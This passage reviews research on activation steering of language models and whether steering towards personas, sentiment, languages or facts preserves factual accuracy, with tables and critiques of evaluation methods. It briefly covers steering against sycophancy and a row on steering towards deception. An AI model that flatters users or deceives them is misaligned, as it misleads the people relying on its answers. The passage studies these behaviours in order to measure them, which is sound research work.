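Scoring rules can also mistake an unusual tone for a wrong answer, as Kelkar and colleagues found in their own data. They were trying to reduce sycophancy, using vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and compared them with a vector built specifically against sycophancy by contrastive activation addition. To check that a less agreeable model didn't start denying true statements, they gave Qwen 3 32B eight true claims and eight false ones. A program first scored the replies by keywords that signal agreement, disagreement, hedging or refusal. An AI reviewer, OpenAI's Astra, later read the saved replies and checked whether the correct fact was there:

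| Steering | Correct by keywords | Correct fact visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sycophancy vector | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Judge | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Skeptic | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Devil's Advocate | 12 of 16 | 13 of 16 (3 unclear) |
| Pacifist, at high strength | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In the keyword scores, the sycophancy vector appears to make the model lose three facts and the Judge vector appears to restore two. The review found no difference between the two vectors. In one case, the model explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, but the keyword program recorded hedging. It also recorded some correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained the words "As an AI". Steering changes how often a model uses such phrases, so a keyword score can change even when the facts don't. The two methods agree only on the Pacifist replies, which had collapsed into repetition.

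The Devil's Advocate replies are the hardest to score. The reviewer could not tell whether the answers about the Second World War, water and objects falling in a vacuum were correct. It credited a sarcastic answer about relativity because it contained the correct content, but under a stricter reading that answer would be unclear too.

This re-scoring is stronger evidence that the keyword count is unreliable than that the vectors are safe. The reviewer knew which vector produced each reply, and no person checked its marks. It gave credit for the target fact even when other statements in the reply were wrong. Of the 144 saved excerpts, 99 reached a 500-character limit, so the reviewer would have missed any later contradiction. Even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 17% on similar questions.

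### Personas in short answers

On school-style questions, a persona can affect an answer's argument more than its facts. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b towards and away from seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. Each model wrote ten answers to each of ten prompts under every setting, always at steering strength 2. The prompts cover science and English for 13- to 16-year-olds. GPT-5.2 marked the answers against the official rubrics, and the researchers converted the marks to a 0-to-1 scale.

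Steering towards the seven traits shifted the average mark by 0.172 for the 4B model and 0.021 for the 32B model, ignoring the direction of the shift. The worst single cases were humour on the 4B model, which lowered marks by 0.420, and evil on gpt-oss-20b, which lowered them by 0.443. The effect also depended on the subject:

| Model | Average shift, English | Average shift, science | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
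| Qwen3-4B | 0.261 | 0.070 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.105 | 0.010 | 11 |

Scores on a question about how substances cross cell membranes hardly changed even under the most damaging traits, while scores on literary analysis fell sharply. This may not show that steering preserves factual knowledge, because the models received the scoring rubric along with each question. A rubric for a factual question may well list the acceptable points, so a steered model could get full marks by repeating them without recalling anything. The 32B ratio is also less reliable than it looks, since none of that model's overall shifts was statistically significant.

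The English answers contained factual failures, including fabricated evidence and internal contradictions, but a single mark for quality doesn't show how common they were. On the 4B model, steering in the opposite direction also lowered marks for all seven traits, and the vector towards "factual" was among the most damaging. Wu and Henriksson conclude that these vectors often disturb the model's representations instead of adjusting its style.

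They also used steered models to grade answers. Steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised the average score it gave to the same answers by 0.233, which matters to anyone who lets a steered model grade its own output.

### Invented events in summaries

Changed facts are easier to find in a summary because it can be checked against the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the models for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability at eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 texts per setting.

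They describe two stages of decline. First, the model invents details that suit the style, such as a happy event in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, it repeats words associated with the vector until the text becomes incoherent. Decline began at higher strengths in larger models, and the threshold also depended on the vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, similarity to human-written summaries stayed flat at steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 for sentiment, but dropped substantially above 1 for toxicity.

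One news article reported that the airline Finnair had to take back its claim that it did not fly through Ukrainian airspace. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B included this in its output. When steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the same model wrote that Finnair had won praise for reassuring passengers and did not fly over Ukraine, then added that the airline had continued to fly there. A rater checking only for positive tone would have missed this contradiction.

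To see how common such changes were, the researchers counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting:

| Model and style | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across both models, steering for sentiment produced 26 contradictions in 100 summaries, against 5 in 50 without steering. Steering for readability produced 15 in 100. It makes sense that sentiment steering produced more, because a gloomy article contains few facts that fit a cheerful summary, whereas any fact can be put in simpler words. The counts for individual conditions are too small to support much on their own, since a rise from one contradiction to three or four could be chance.

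Still, the 8B model's contradictions rose at steering strengths where the automatic similarity scores stayed flat. Braun and colleagues warn that such scores cannot fully capture subtle invented facts. Their experiment also tested whether the model could faithfully repeat correct facts from the prompt, rather than recall them.

### The same meaning in another language?

Simple string matching doesn't work when the language of a reply changes, so evaluators often use similarity scores such as BERTScore. These can give a high score to "The tower is in Paris" paired with a Chinese sentence that puts the tower in Rome, because nearly everything except the city matches.

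Srivastav steered seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters between English, Chinese and Spanish, using a direction in the activations that separates the two languages in each pair. The study used BERTScore to compare each steered reply with the same model's unsteered greedy reply. An LLM judge that did not know which reply was steered also rated how well meaning was preserved in 800 pairs. BERTScore and the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 across replies, so BERTScore is informative but often wrong about individual replies.

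Qwen 3.5-2B had some of the best results when it switched from Chinese to English without repeating itself, with an average BERTScore of 0.924, compared with 0.864 overall. But the judge found that only 13 of the 18 replies preserved the facts of the original, and that two contradicted it. Eighteen replies are too few for a precise rate, but they show that average similarity can be high even when more than a quarter of replies change the facts. As in other before-and-after comparisons, a corrected mistake would also count as a changed fact.

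### Attempts to lower the cost

One approach is to steer less. Braun and colleagues found that when the prompt also asked for the target sentiment, Gemma 3 12B reached a given shift in sentiment at a steering strength of about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for steering alone. They also tried switching the steering vector off for any token whose activation already lay beyond the average example of the wanted style, which reduced the damage to the text but weakened the style. They counted contradictions only under ordinary steering, so it remains unclear whether either method prevents invented facts.

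The rule for choosing which tokens to steer can lower accuracy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method, StTP, that acts only when a token's activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered for honesty, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so StTP steered text that needed no correction and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. StMP, another method in the paper, stayed within about three points of the unsteered model.

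The choice of which layers to steer also matters. *Steering by Influence* (2026) found that leaving the first and last layers unsteered weakened control but gave higher MMLU scores and lower perplexity. The researchers suggest that this helps the model process the text before steering starts and form its output after steering ends, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, narrow the intervention much further, to the attention heads that contribute most to a persona's steering vector. In both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas they tried. Steering only those heads should leave most of the information in the residual stream undisturbed.

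To compare this with steering elsewhere in the model, the researchers varied the strength and plotted persona scores against coherence scores, both rated from 0 to 100 by an LLM judge. They calculated the average persona score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour on Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7 and ordinary steering of the residual stream scored 17.8. Across six personas, each amplified and suppressed, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

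This is good evidence that the method preserves coherence, but not that it preserves accuracy, because the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Izawa and colleagues measured other abilities with MMLU, perplexity and an instruction-following test. Steering the heads usually did best on these too, but when the researchers amplified harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores less. They also switched the heads off, which weakened the personas without lowering MMLU scores. So the heads don't seem necessary for the knowledge MMLU tests, though strong steering through them could still interfere with it.

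MMLU was an insensitive test in these experiments. Even with ordinary steering, scores moved by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, including at strengths where the text had already collapsed. Under Auto Steer, by contrast, the loss was 20 points. The amount of text before the answer may explain some of the difference. Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, so if their models answered with little more than a letter, the vector had almost no text to disrupt. The models in the 14-style experiment had to reason to an answer under steering and then include the tag.

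Neither result shows whether a model steered toward humour still answers correctly when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. A direct test of the style heads would steer one copy of the model through those heads and another through the residual stream, to the same humour score, then ask both copies open questions that the unsteered model had answered correctly. The judge would need instructions to accept the right name in any tone.

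## Can steering itself supply or redirect a fact?

Some researchers steer a model to change its facts rather than its style. Suppose a user mentions that their dog's name is Pepper, and a later conversation no longer contains that sentence. A steering vector added in the later conversation could have any of these effects:

| Effect | What the steered model does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a word likelier | Writes "Pepper" | The word appears |
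| Selects a fact | Gives one answer that it already has, in its weights or its prompt, instead of another | The answer still changes correctly when the question changes |
| Inserts a fact | Uses a fact that is in neither its weights nor its prompt | The model completes tasks that need the fact but don't ask for it |

All three can put "Pepper" in the reply, so a search for the word can't tell them apart.

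### A memory made of activations

Jumle tested insertion by building a memory out of steering vectors, without training the model or changing its weights. To store a fact, the method runs the model on a few ordinary follow-up messages twice, once after the sentence containing the fact and once without it. The stored shift is a weighted average of the differences between the two runs:

Δ = Σ wₜ (hₜ with the fact − hₜ without it)

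Here hₜ is the activation at token t of the follow-up message. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are larger where the model's next-token predictions were less certain.

The method stores each shift under a key computed from the follow-up messages alone, so the key represents the situation rather than the fact. In a later conversation, the method computes a new key from the user's text and compares it with the stored ones. If one is similar enough, a gate opens and the method adds the shift, multiplied by the steering strength, at three late layers. Otherwise the model runs as usual. The method stores shifts under keys with the same formula that ROME and MEMIT use for weights.

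The experiment tested Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B on 12 facts about a user: seven names of pets, relatives, a friend and a boss, plus a job, favourite colour, home town, first language and university. Some prompts asked for the fact directly. Others asked for something that required the fact, such as a short birthday message to the user's sister. Half of the yes/no questions contained the right name and half contained a wrong one. Each prompt got one greedy reply and four sampled ones, with the same random numbers in every condition.

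With the gate operating normally, about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts matched the unsteered model's replies token for token, compared with 6% and 10% when Jumle forced the gate open. Three controls replaced the stored shift with a random vector of the same size, the shift for another fact, or a shift stored from a neutral sentence. None produced the target word, so the stored shift carries something specific to the fact.

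### Mention without use

The main score was clean use, which requires a coherent reply that uses the correct value as a fact about the user. These are the results for prompts that need the fact without asking for it:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean use with the fact in the prompt | 96% | 98% |
| Clean use at the best steering strength (1) | 15% | 12% |
| Fact mentioned but not cleanly used, at strength 2 | 89% | 86% |

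Most failures at strength 2 were loops of repeated words. Asked for the dog's name, a steered model typically replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". A search for the target word would have counted at least 86% of the replies as correct, making the models' memory look nearly perfect. At lower strengths, the models usually answered that they didn't know. None of the four strengths tested, from 0.5 to 3, made the facts usable.

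The loops could hide a fact that the model would use in a shorter answer. The yes/no questions check for this, because they need only one word. Without the memory, both models answered "No" every time, scoring 50%. With the fact in the prompt, they scored 94%. Steering never raised the score, and at strength 2 it lowered the smaller model's by 15 points. In the larger model, it pushed answers towards "Yes" by about the same amount whether "Yes" was right or wrong, so an evaluator who asked only "Is my dog called Pepper?" could have mistaken that push for knowledge.

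The original judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was also one of the models being tested, so Jumle had four other models re-mark all 34,200 replies from the study. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was clearly unreliable, because 48% of the replies it credited with using a fact didn't contain the word, compared with 1% for each of the other three. After Jumle excluded it, the main result held with every remaining judge. No person checked the marks, although the original plan included a human audit. Checking whether credited replies contain the word is useful in other studies too, because a reply can't use a name it doesn't contain.

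Preferences survived somewhat better than facts, but some were reversed. Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" in three ways, each time subtracting a different comparison. The larger model later recommended jazz when the comparison was the follow-up messages alone or an average over similar sentences about other genres. It avoided jazz when the comparison was "I'm a huge jazz fan". The first two versions seem to have preserved the topic but not the dislike.

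### Why a fixed shift can't look up a fact

Jumle explains the failure by comparing the shift with attention. When the fact is in the prompt, attention can retrieve what is relevant to each new question. Writing a birthday message requires putting the sister's name in the right place, while answering "Is my dog called Max?" requires comparing two names. The stored shift is an average computed before the question is asked, and the method adds it at every position where the gate is open. Averaging removes whatever depends on the question, so the shift mainly makes the model more likely to produce the word itself.

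Jumle passed the stored shifts through the model's output layer to see which words they made more likely. The target word reached the top ten of about 248,000 tokens only in roughly the last sixth of the network. Halfway through, its median rank was about 70,000. This technique is less reliable in earlier layers, but the result fits the account that the shifts encode what to say rather than a fact the model can reason with.

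In a separate experiment on facts in the prompt, Jumle ran a model on "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and on the same text with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". Copying the activations at the dog's name from one run to the other completely switched which name the model preferred, but copying those at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The answer therefore depends on attention reaching the place where the user stated the fact, and a shift does not provide such a place. The test covered only seven facts and two small models.

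Jumle calls the account "an interpretation that fits the results, not a proof". The account applies to fixed averages, not to every way of changing activations. Jumle cites a similar memory that does carry facts because its designers trained the model to read it.

### A learned change can insert an answer

A method that adapts the change to the current activation does much better on the usual editing tests. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, describe a steering method called MEGA. For each edit, it collects activations from one set of prompts that represents the model's current behaviour and another that represents the wanted behaviour. It then fits a map between them:

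m(h) = Ah + b

Ordinary steering only adds a vector, like b, whereas the matrix A makes the change depend on the activation h. MEGA works in a compressed version of the activations, across many middle and late layers, and only when a detector decides that the prompt concerns the edited fact. The researchers tested it on 120 CounterFact edits and 120 edits of popular facts from RippleEdits. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

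| Test | ROME | MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: edit prompt | 100% | 99% |
| CounterFact: rewordings | 81% | 91% |
| Popular facts: edit prompt | 99% | 82% |
| Popular facts: a fact about the new answer, such as the new sibling's profession | 20% | 7% |
| Popular facts: subject described indirectly, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" | 4% | 25% |
| Popular facts: other facts about the subject stay the same | 53% | 33% |

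Steering can therefore reliably make a model give a new answer, even when someone rewords the question. The low scores for related facts suggest that the model often can't infer other facts from that answer, even though the data used to fit the popular edits included ten prompts about logical implications.

The last row suggests that the map often changes answers to other questions about the same person. If it mainly promotes the new name whenever the subject comes up, it would do well on rewordings and badly on these other questions. MEGA also kept the new answer in at least 97% of CounterFact tests where the prompt insisted that answer was wrong. The edit may be robust, or the output may no longer respond to the rest of the prompt. The scores don't measure clean use, so MEGA still needs a test like the birthday message.

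### Redirecting what the model looks up

Steering needs to change less when the model already knows the answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) redirected Gemma 2 2B from one known fact to another. They used sparse autoencoders to find features, then linked features in neighbouring layers that became active on the same tokens. After removing features common in ordinary text, they found groups that corresponded to countries, such as China, and to relations, such as "capital of".

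Steering the model meant switching off one group and amplifying another. When asked for China's capital, the model normally answers "Beijing". Replacing the China group with the Nigeria group changed the answer to "Abuja". Keeping the China group but replacing the "capital" group with the "language" group gave "Chinese", and replacing both gave "English", Nigeria's official language.

These changes are hard to explain as a push towards one word. The Nigeria group led to "Abuja", "Naira" or "English" depending on the relation, so the model was still looking up an answer. The contrast with the stored "Pepper" may come from where each intervention acts in the model. Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, early enough to change which country the model looked up, whereas Jumle added shifts close to the output. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

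Deng and colleagues report these success rates for ten countries and three relations:

| What they changed | Whole group of features | Single strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, at 93%, 97% and 92%. The method was less dependable for other kinds of knowledge. When the researchers changed both parts of a question, it succeeded on 64% of translations and 19% of verb transformations, such as finding an antonym.

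The country scores are also somewhat generous. Replies were at most five tokens long and passed if they contained a correct answer, so the test would miss any repetition after that. Several countries share a currency or a language, and if the researchers kept those pairs, a method that did nothing would pass 12 of the 270 country changes, or about 4%. They also chose the steering strength that scored best on the same task. Country steering worked 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10, but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25.

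Even perfect scores would show only that steering can select a fact the model already stores, not that it can insert a new one. The unsteered model answered every original question correctly, so it already stored Nigeria's capital before anyone amplified the Nigeria features.

### Choosing between stored and supplied answers

A model's weights and its prompt may also supply different answers to the same question. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, created such conflicts by putting a false statement before a question, as in "The capital of France is Lyon. What is the capital of France?" They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

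Their steering vector is the average activation at the end of the question alone, minus the average when the false text comes first. Adding it should favour the model's own answer, and subtracting it should favour the supplied one. A program searched each reply for both answers and gave it one of four labels: own answer only, supplied answer only, both or neither. The table shows the share of replies with only the wanted answer, before and after steering, on a dataset called NQ-Swap:

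| Model | Steering towards its own answer | Steering towards the supplied answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering along a single direction can clearly influence which answer a model gives, though the effect varies widely between models and some replies barely change. When the supplied text put the George V Coast in Africa, one model kept answering "Africa" at every steering strength shown, although it had correctly answered "Antarctica" without that text.

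The "both" label covers different kinds of replies. Llama's reply that the first Ninja Turtles comic came out "in 1984, not 1999" contains both dates but gives 1984 as the answer. Another reply just gave two names. Lou and colleagues compared the program's labels with an LLM judge's on 100 replies from each of four datasets. The totals were similar, though that doesn't show that the two methods agreed about individual replies. The largest gap was on MacNoise, where the judge labeled 8% of replies "both" and the program labeled 1%.

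Missing replies could matter more on CounterFact. When the researchers applied Llama's NQ-Swap vector to it, the share of replies with only the model's own answer rose from 36.1% to 48.1%, but the number of valid replies fell from 2,160 to 1,565 over the same range of strengths. If the percentages are shares of valid replies, the number of own answers fell slightly, from about 780 to 753. On another dataset, ParaConflict, the share rose from 15.9% to 85.6% with hardly any lost replies, so missing replies can't explain that result.

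Using the vector to steer towards stored knowledge also lowered accuracy, even when the prompt contained only the question and no competing answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80.8% on MacNoise, 84.2% on MemoTrap and 88.8% on CounterFact, but only to 98.0% on ParaConflict.

### Steering how a model uses a note

Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TASK Memory*, separate choosing a fact from storing it. They kept each new fact as a text note and trained two steering vectors for it. One makes the model use the note when the question is about that fact, and the other makes the model ignore the note when the question is about something else. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 300 CounterFact facts. The last column counts answers about neighbouring subjects that wrongly repeat the note:

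| Condition | New answer to rewordings | Note's answer given for a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| No note, no steering | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Steering only | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Note only | 88.2% | 39.2% |
| Note and a vector that is always on | 88.2% | 43.5% |
| Note and the two trained vectors | 96.7% | 7.5% |

The trained vectors greatly changed how the model used a note, but they didn't supply the fact when the note was missing. Vectors trained for a different note still gave about 60% of the improvement in the overall score, which suggests that much of what training added was a general rule for using notes.

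Zhao and colleagues trained these vectors with the notes present and had no reason to put the facts in the vectors, so the 1.7% isn't evidence that a vector can never store a fact. The vectors also did harm when used without the note. Of the questions about neighbouring subjects that the unsteered model had answered correctly, the steered model got about 16% wrong.

### Steering towards Marie Curie

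A well-known name makes it harder to tell inserting a fact from selecting one. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a study that also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The public figures included Marie Curie, Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100:

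| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The pattern fits Bas and Novak's conclusion that it is hard to inject knowledge by steering, but the ratings measure how well a reply matches a persona, not whether its facts are correct. A reply could score well for its convincing voice despite giving the wrong birthplace, or score poorly for being dull despite being accurate. Steering also made replies less coherent, which may have lowered the persona ratings.

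The comparison doesn't really test insertion either, because Llama almost certainly stores the main facts of Curie's life already and needs to select them rather than learn them. A prompt makes this easy by giving her name, while the vector has to select the facts without it. The researchers steered only one layer, and the results for countries suggest that changing a group of features across several layers might work better.

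In a more direct test, the evaluator would first ask the unsteered model factual questions about Curie and keep those it answers correctly. The evaluator would then steer the model towards Curie and ask the same questions in the second person, such as "Where were you born?", without naming her. "Warsaw" in a coherent answer would show that steering had selected the right fact. To test insertion, the evaluator would have to repeat the procedure with an invented scientist whose biography the model could not have learned in training.

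## How can one evaluation measure facts and behaviour together?

An evaluator who steers a model towards a cheerful tone wants replies that are both cheerful and correct. Suppose 80% of the steered replies are cheerful and 80% keep the fact. If the same replies pass both tests, the share that does both is 80%. If the replies that lose the fact are all different from the ones that miss the tone, it is only 60%. In general, when shares a and b of the replies pass two tests, joint success (the share that passes both) lies between

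max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Multiplying the two shares gives 64%, but that is correct only if the tests are independent. They may well not be, because the replies with the strongest tone could also be the most likely to lose the fact.

Adding more tests widens the range of possible joint success rates. If an editor scores 90% on each of CounterFact's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood tests, anywhere from 70% to 90% of its edits could pass all three. The harmonic mean of the three scores is also 90%, but it can't narrow the range because it is calculated from the same averages. To measure joint success, an evaluator has to apply every test to the same replies, or to the same edits, and count those that pass them all.

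### Counting lost and gained facts

Averages can also hide losses when an evaluator compares a model before and after a change. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, and an intervention then makes it lose 15 of those answers and gain 12 others:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 137 | 63 | 200 |

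Accuracy falls only from 70% to 68.5%, but the model has lost 15 of the 140 facts it knew (10.7%).

McNemar's test checks whether a paired table like this one shows a real change in accuracy. It uses only the 27 answers that changed. If the intervention had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of 15 or more losses among the 27 changes would then be 35%, so the table is weak evidence that accuracy fell.

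The test checks only whether losses outnumber gains, so it doesn't show that the facts survived. With 50 losses and 50 gains, it would detect no change. To measure fact preservation, the evaluator should report the loss rate among known facts with its own confidence interval. Here, the 95% Wilson interval is 6.6% to 16.9%.

The test works well for small drops in accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies a one-sided version to a model with some of its internal numbers stored less precisely to save computing. The test detected a 0.79% drop in accuracy, with a p-value of 0.000017. The paper also points out that answers often flip between right and wrong even when nobody has changed the model. An evaluator should therefore run the unchanged model twice. If the second run loses 6 of the 140 facts, the intervention probably didn't cause all 15 losses.

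### Joint scores without a test of facts

Some steering evaluations already require one reply to pass several tests. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steer a model towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it responds to ordinary instructions. A judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is

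3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of the three marks is zero. Because the formula applies to each reply before averaging, a model can't do well by mentioning the bridge in half its replies and answering properly in the other half.

None of the three marks depends on whether the reply is true. The instruction mark measures only how closely the reply relates to the topic. If someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, a fluent reply that puts it next to the Golden Gate Bridge could get full marks. Goyal and Daumé (2026) make a similar criticism in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, noting that the benchmark requires the concept to be included even if the output makes no sense.

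The benchmark's results also depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. Wu and colleagues concluded that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose the features and picked a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's LoRA result but still did worse than prompting.

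*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rubric. The judge gives 0 if the concept is missing, 1 if it appears in a coherent and relevant answer, and 2 if steering has broken the answer. These numbers are labels rather than a scale, so an average of 1 could mean every reply succeeded or none did. The researchers labelled 1.4 million replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Across all steering strengths, between 10.7% and 23.2% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method. The success rate rose with strength at first and then fell.

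Two features of this study are worth copying. The researchers left out any combination of prompt and concept for which the unsteered reply already showed the concept, so steering got no credit for it. They also compared the judge's labels with people's on 600 replies and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Because the rubric doesn't mention facts, this agreement is little evidence of how well the judge assesses them. For example, a cheerful, coherent reply that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome could still be labelled 1.

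Whether a wrong fact should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also requires each reply to meet two criteria. But one of its targets is readable answers that are factually wrong or nonsensical, so a wrong fact is part of the intended result for that target.

### Testing facts on separate prompts

Other evaluations test facts, but on different prompts from those that test the behaviour. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning what steering should leave unchanged. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity covers that related behaviour on unfamiliar or misleading prompts.

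In their question-answering experiment, they steered models to trust a passage that contradicts what the model remembers. For example, the passage might say that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. The steered model should answer "Duke", but it should still answer "Arkansas" when there is no passage, or when the passage is about Kentucky's win in 1996. The table shows accuracy before and after steering with a difference between average activations:

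| Model | Follows the contradicting passage | Recalls the fact, no passage | Recalls the fact, irrelevant passage | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% | 55% → 62% |
| Qwen 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% | 62% → 60% |
| Llama 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% | 49% → 44% |
| Gemma 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% | 29% → 24% |

The other four steering methods gave similar results. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, the change in recall without a passage ranged from −7 to +5 points, while recall with an irrelevant passage fell by 10 to 25 points. An evaluator who asked questions only without a passage would have concluded that steering had little effect on factual recall.

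The first three columns use exact match, but a change in answer format probably doesn't explain the drop, because it would also have lowered recall without a passage. The scores don't show whether the models answered "Kentucky", gave some other wrong answer or didn't answer. They are also net changes, so the small shifts in the no-passage column could come from larger losses and gains that mostly cancel out.

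Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, reduce the cancelling problem by squaring the changes. They measure how well steering changes its target, then combine the changes on all the other datasets into one figure, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

The datasets include questions drawn from Wikipedia and a test of common misconceptions. If scores on four datasets change by −10, +10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement (the root mean square of the changes) is 7.1. Squaring stops a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another. Gains and losses on individual facts within a dataset can still cancel, and entanglement counts improvements as side effects.

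In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose the steering strength at which each method best produces the target behaviour on calibration data, then keep it fixed for all later tests. To pass, a method must control the behaviour, preserve accuracy on four sets of general questions (including MMLU), and keep working when the prompt is disguised or reworded.

The paper gives full verdicts for two methods on four models, with refusal as the target. All eight combinations failed the first gate. On every model, contrastive activation addition passed the accuracy gate and the other method, ITI, failed it. Only one combination passed the third gate.

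Fixing the strength in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing a different one for each test. But the rule for choosing it doesn't take accuracy into account, so a method that fails the second gate might have passed at a slightly lower strength. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single strength doesn't show the whole trade-off. All their tests are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether a model states a fact correctly when it writes its own answer.

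### A case where the trade-off is visible

Experiments on preventative steering show what an evaluator can learn by reporting behaviour and facts together. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training pushes the model less towards that trait, and then removes the vector. Ordinary steering instead pushes the model away from the trait after fine-tuning.

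The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with 20 versions of each question and answer. They suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts would also make it more willing to invent things. To check, they rated 200 replies for hallucination on a scale of 0 to 100, asked a newly worded question about each fact, and ran MMLU. They then compared the two kinds of steering at the strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level of about 20:

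| Model | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned, with ordinary steering (strength 2) | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Fine-tuned, with preventative steering (strength 1.25) | 79% | Largely preserved |

Without steering, the fine-tuned model answered 93% of the new questions but hallucinated more. When the two kinds of steering were compared at the same hallucination score, the model lost far more facts under ordinary steering, a difference the hallucination score alone would not have shown. Under ordinary steering, at least 56% of the new facts went from right to wrong, and the figure would be higher if any others went from wrong to right.

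Some of these failures may be refusals rather than lost facts, because steering against hallucination could make a model say "I don't know" more often. The hallucination and fact scores also come from different questions, so they can't show how many replies gave the right fact without inventing anything else.

The same gap appears in all the designs that test facts:

| Evaluation | Tests facts? | Same reply must pass every test? | Strength or other settings chosen on separate data? |
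|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Yes | No, compares many strengths |
| Goyal and Daumé | Yes, with and without a passage | No | Yes |
| Siu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | Partly, through exam questions | No | Yes |
| Preventative steering | Yes, new facts and MMLU | No | No, compares many strengths |

### A protocol for facts and style

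The protocol below tests facts and behaviour in the same replies, using the example of steering a model towards a cheerful tone. Most of its parts come from published studies, but the numerical thresholds and the joint score for fact and style are suggestions. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure.

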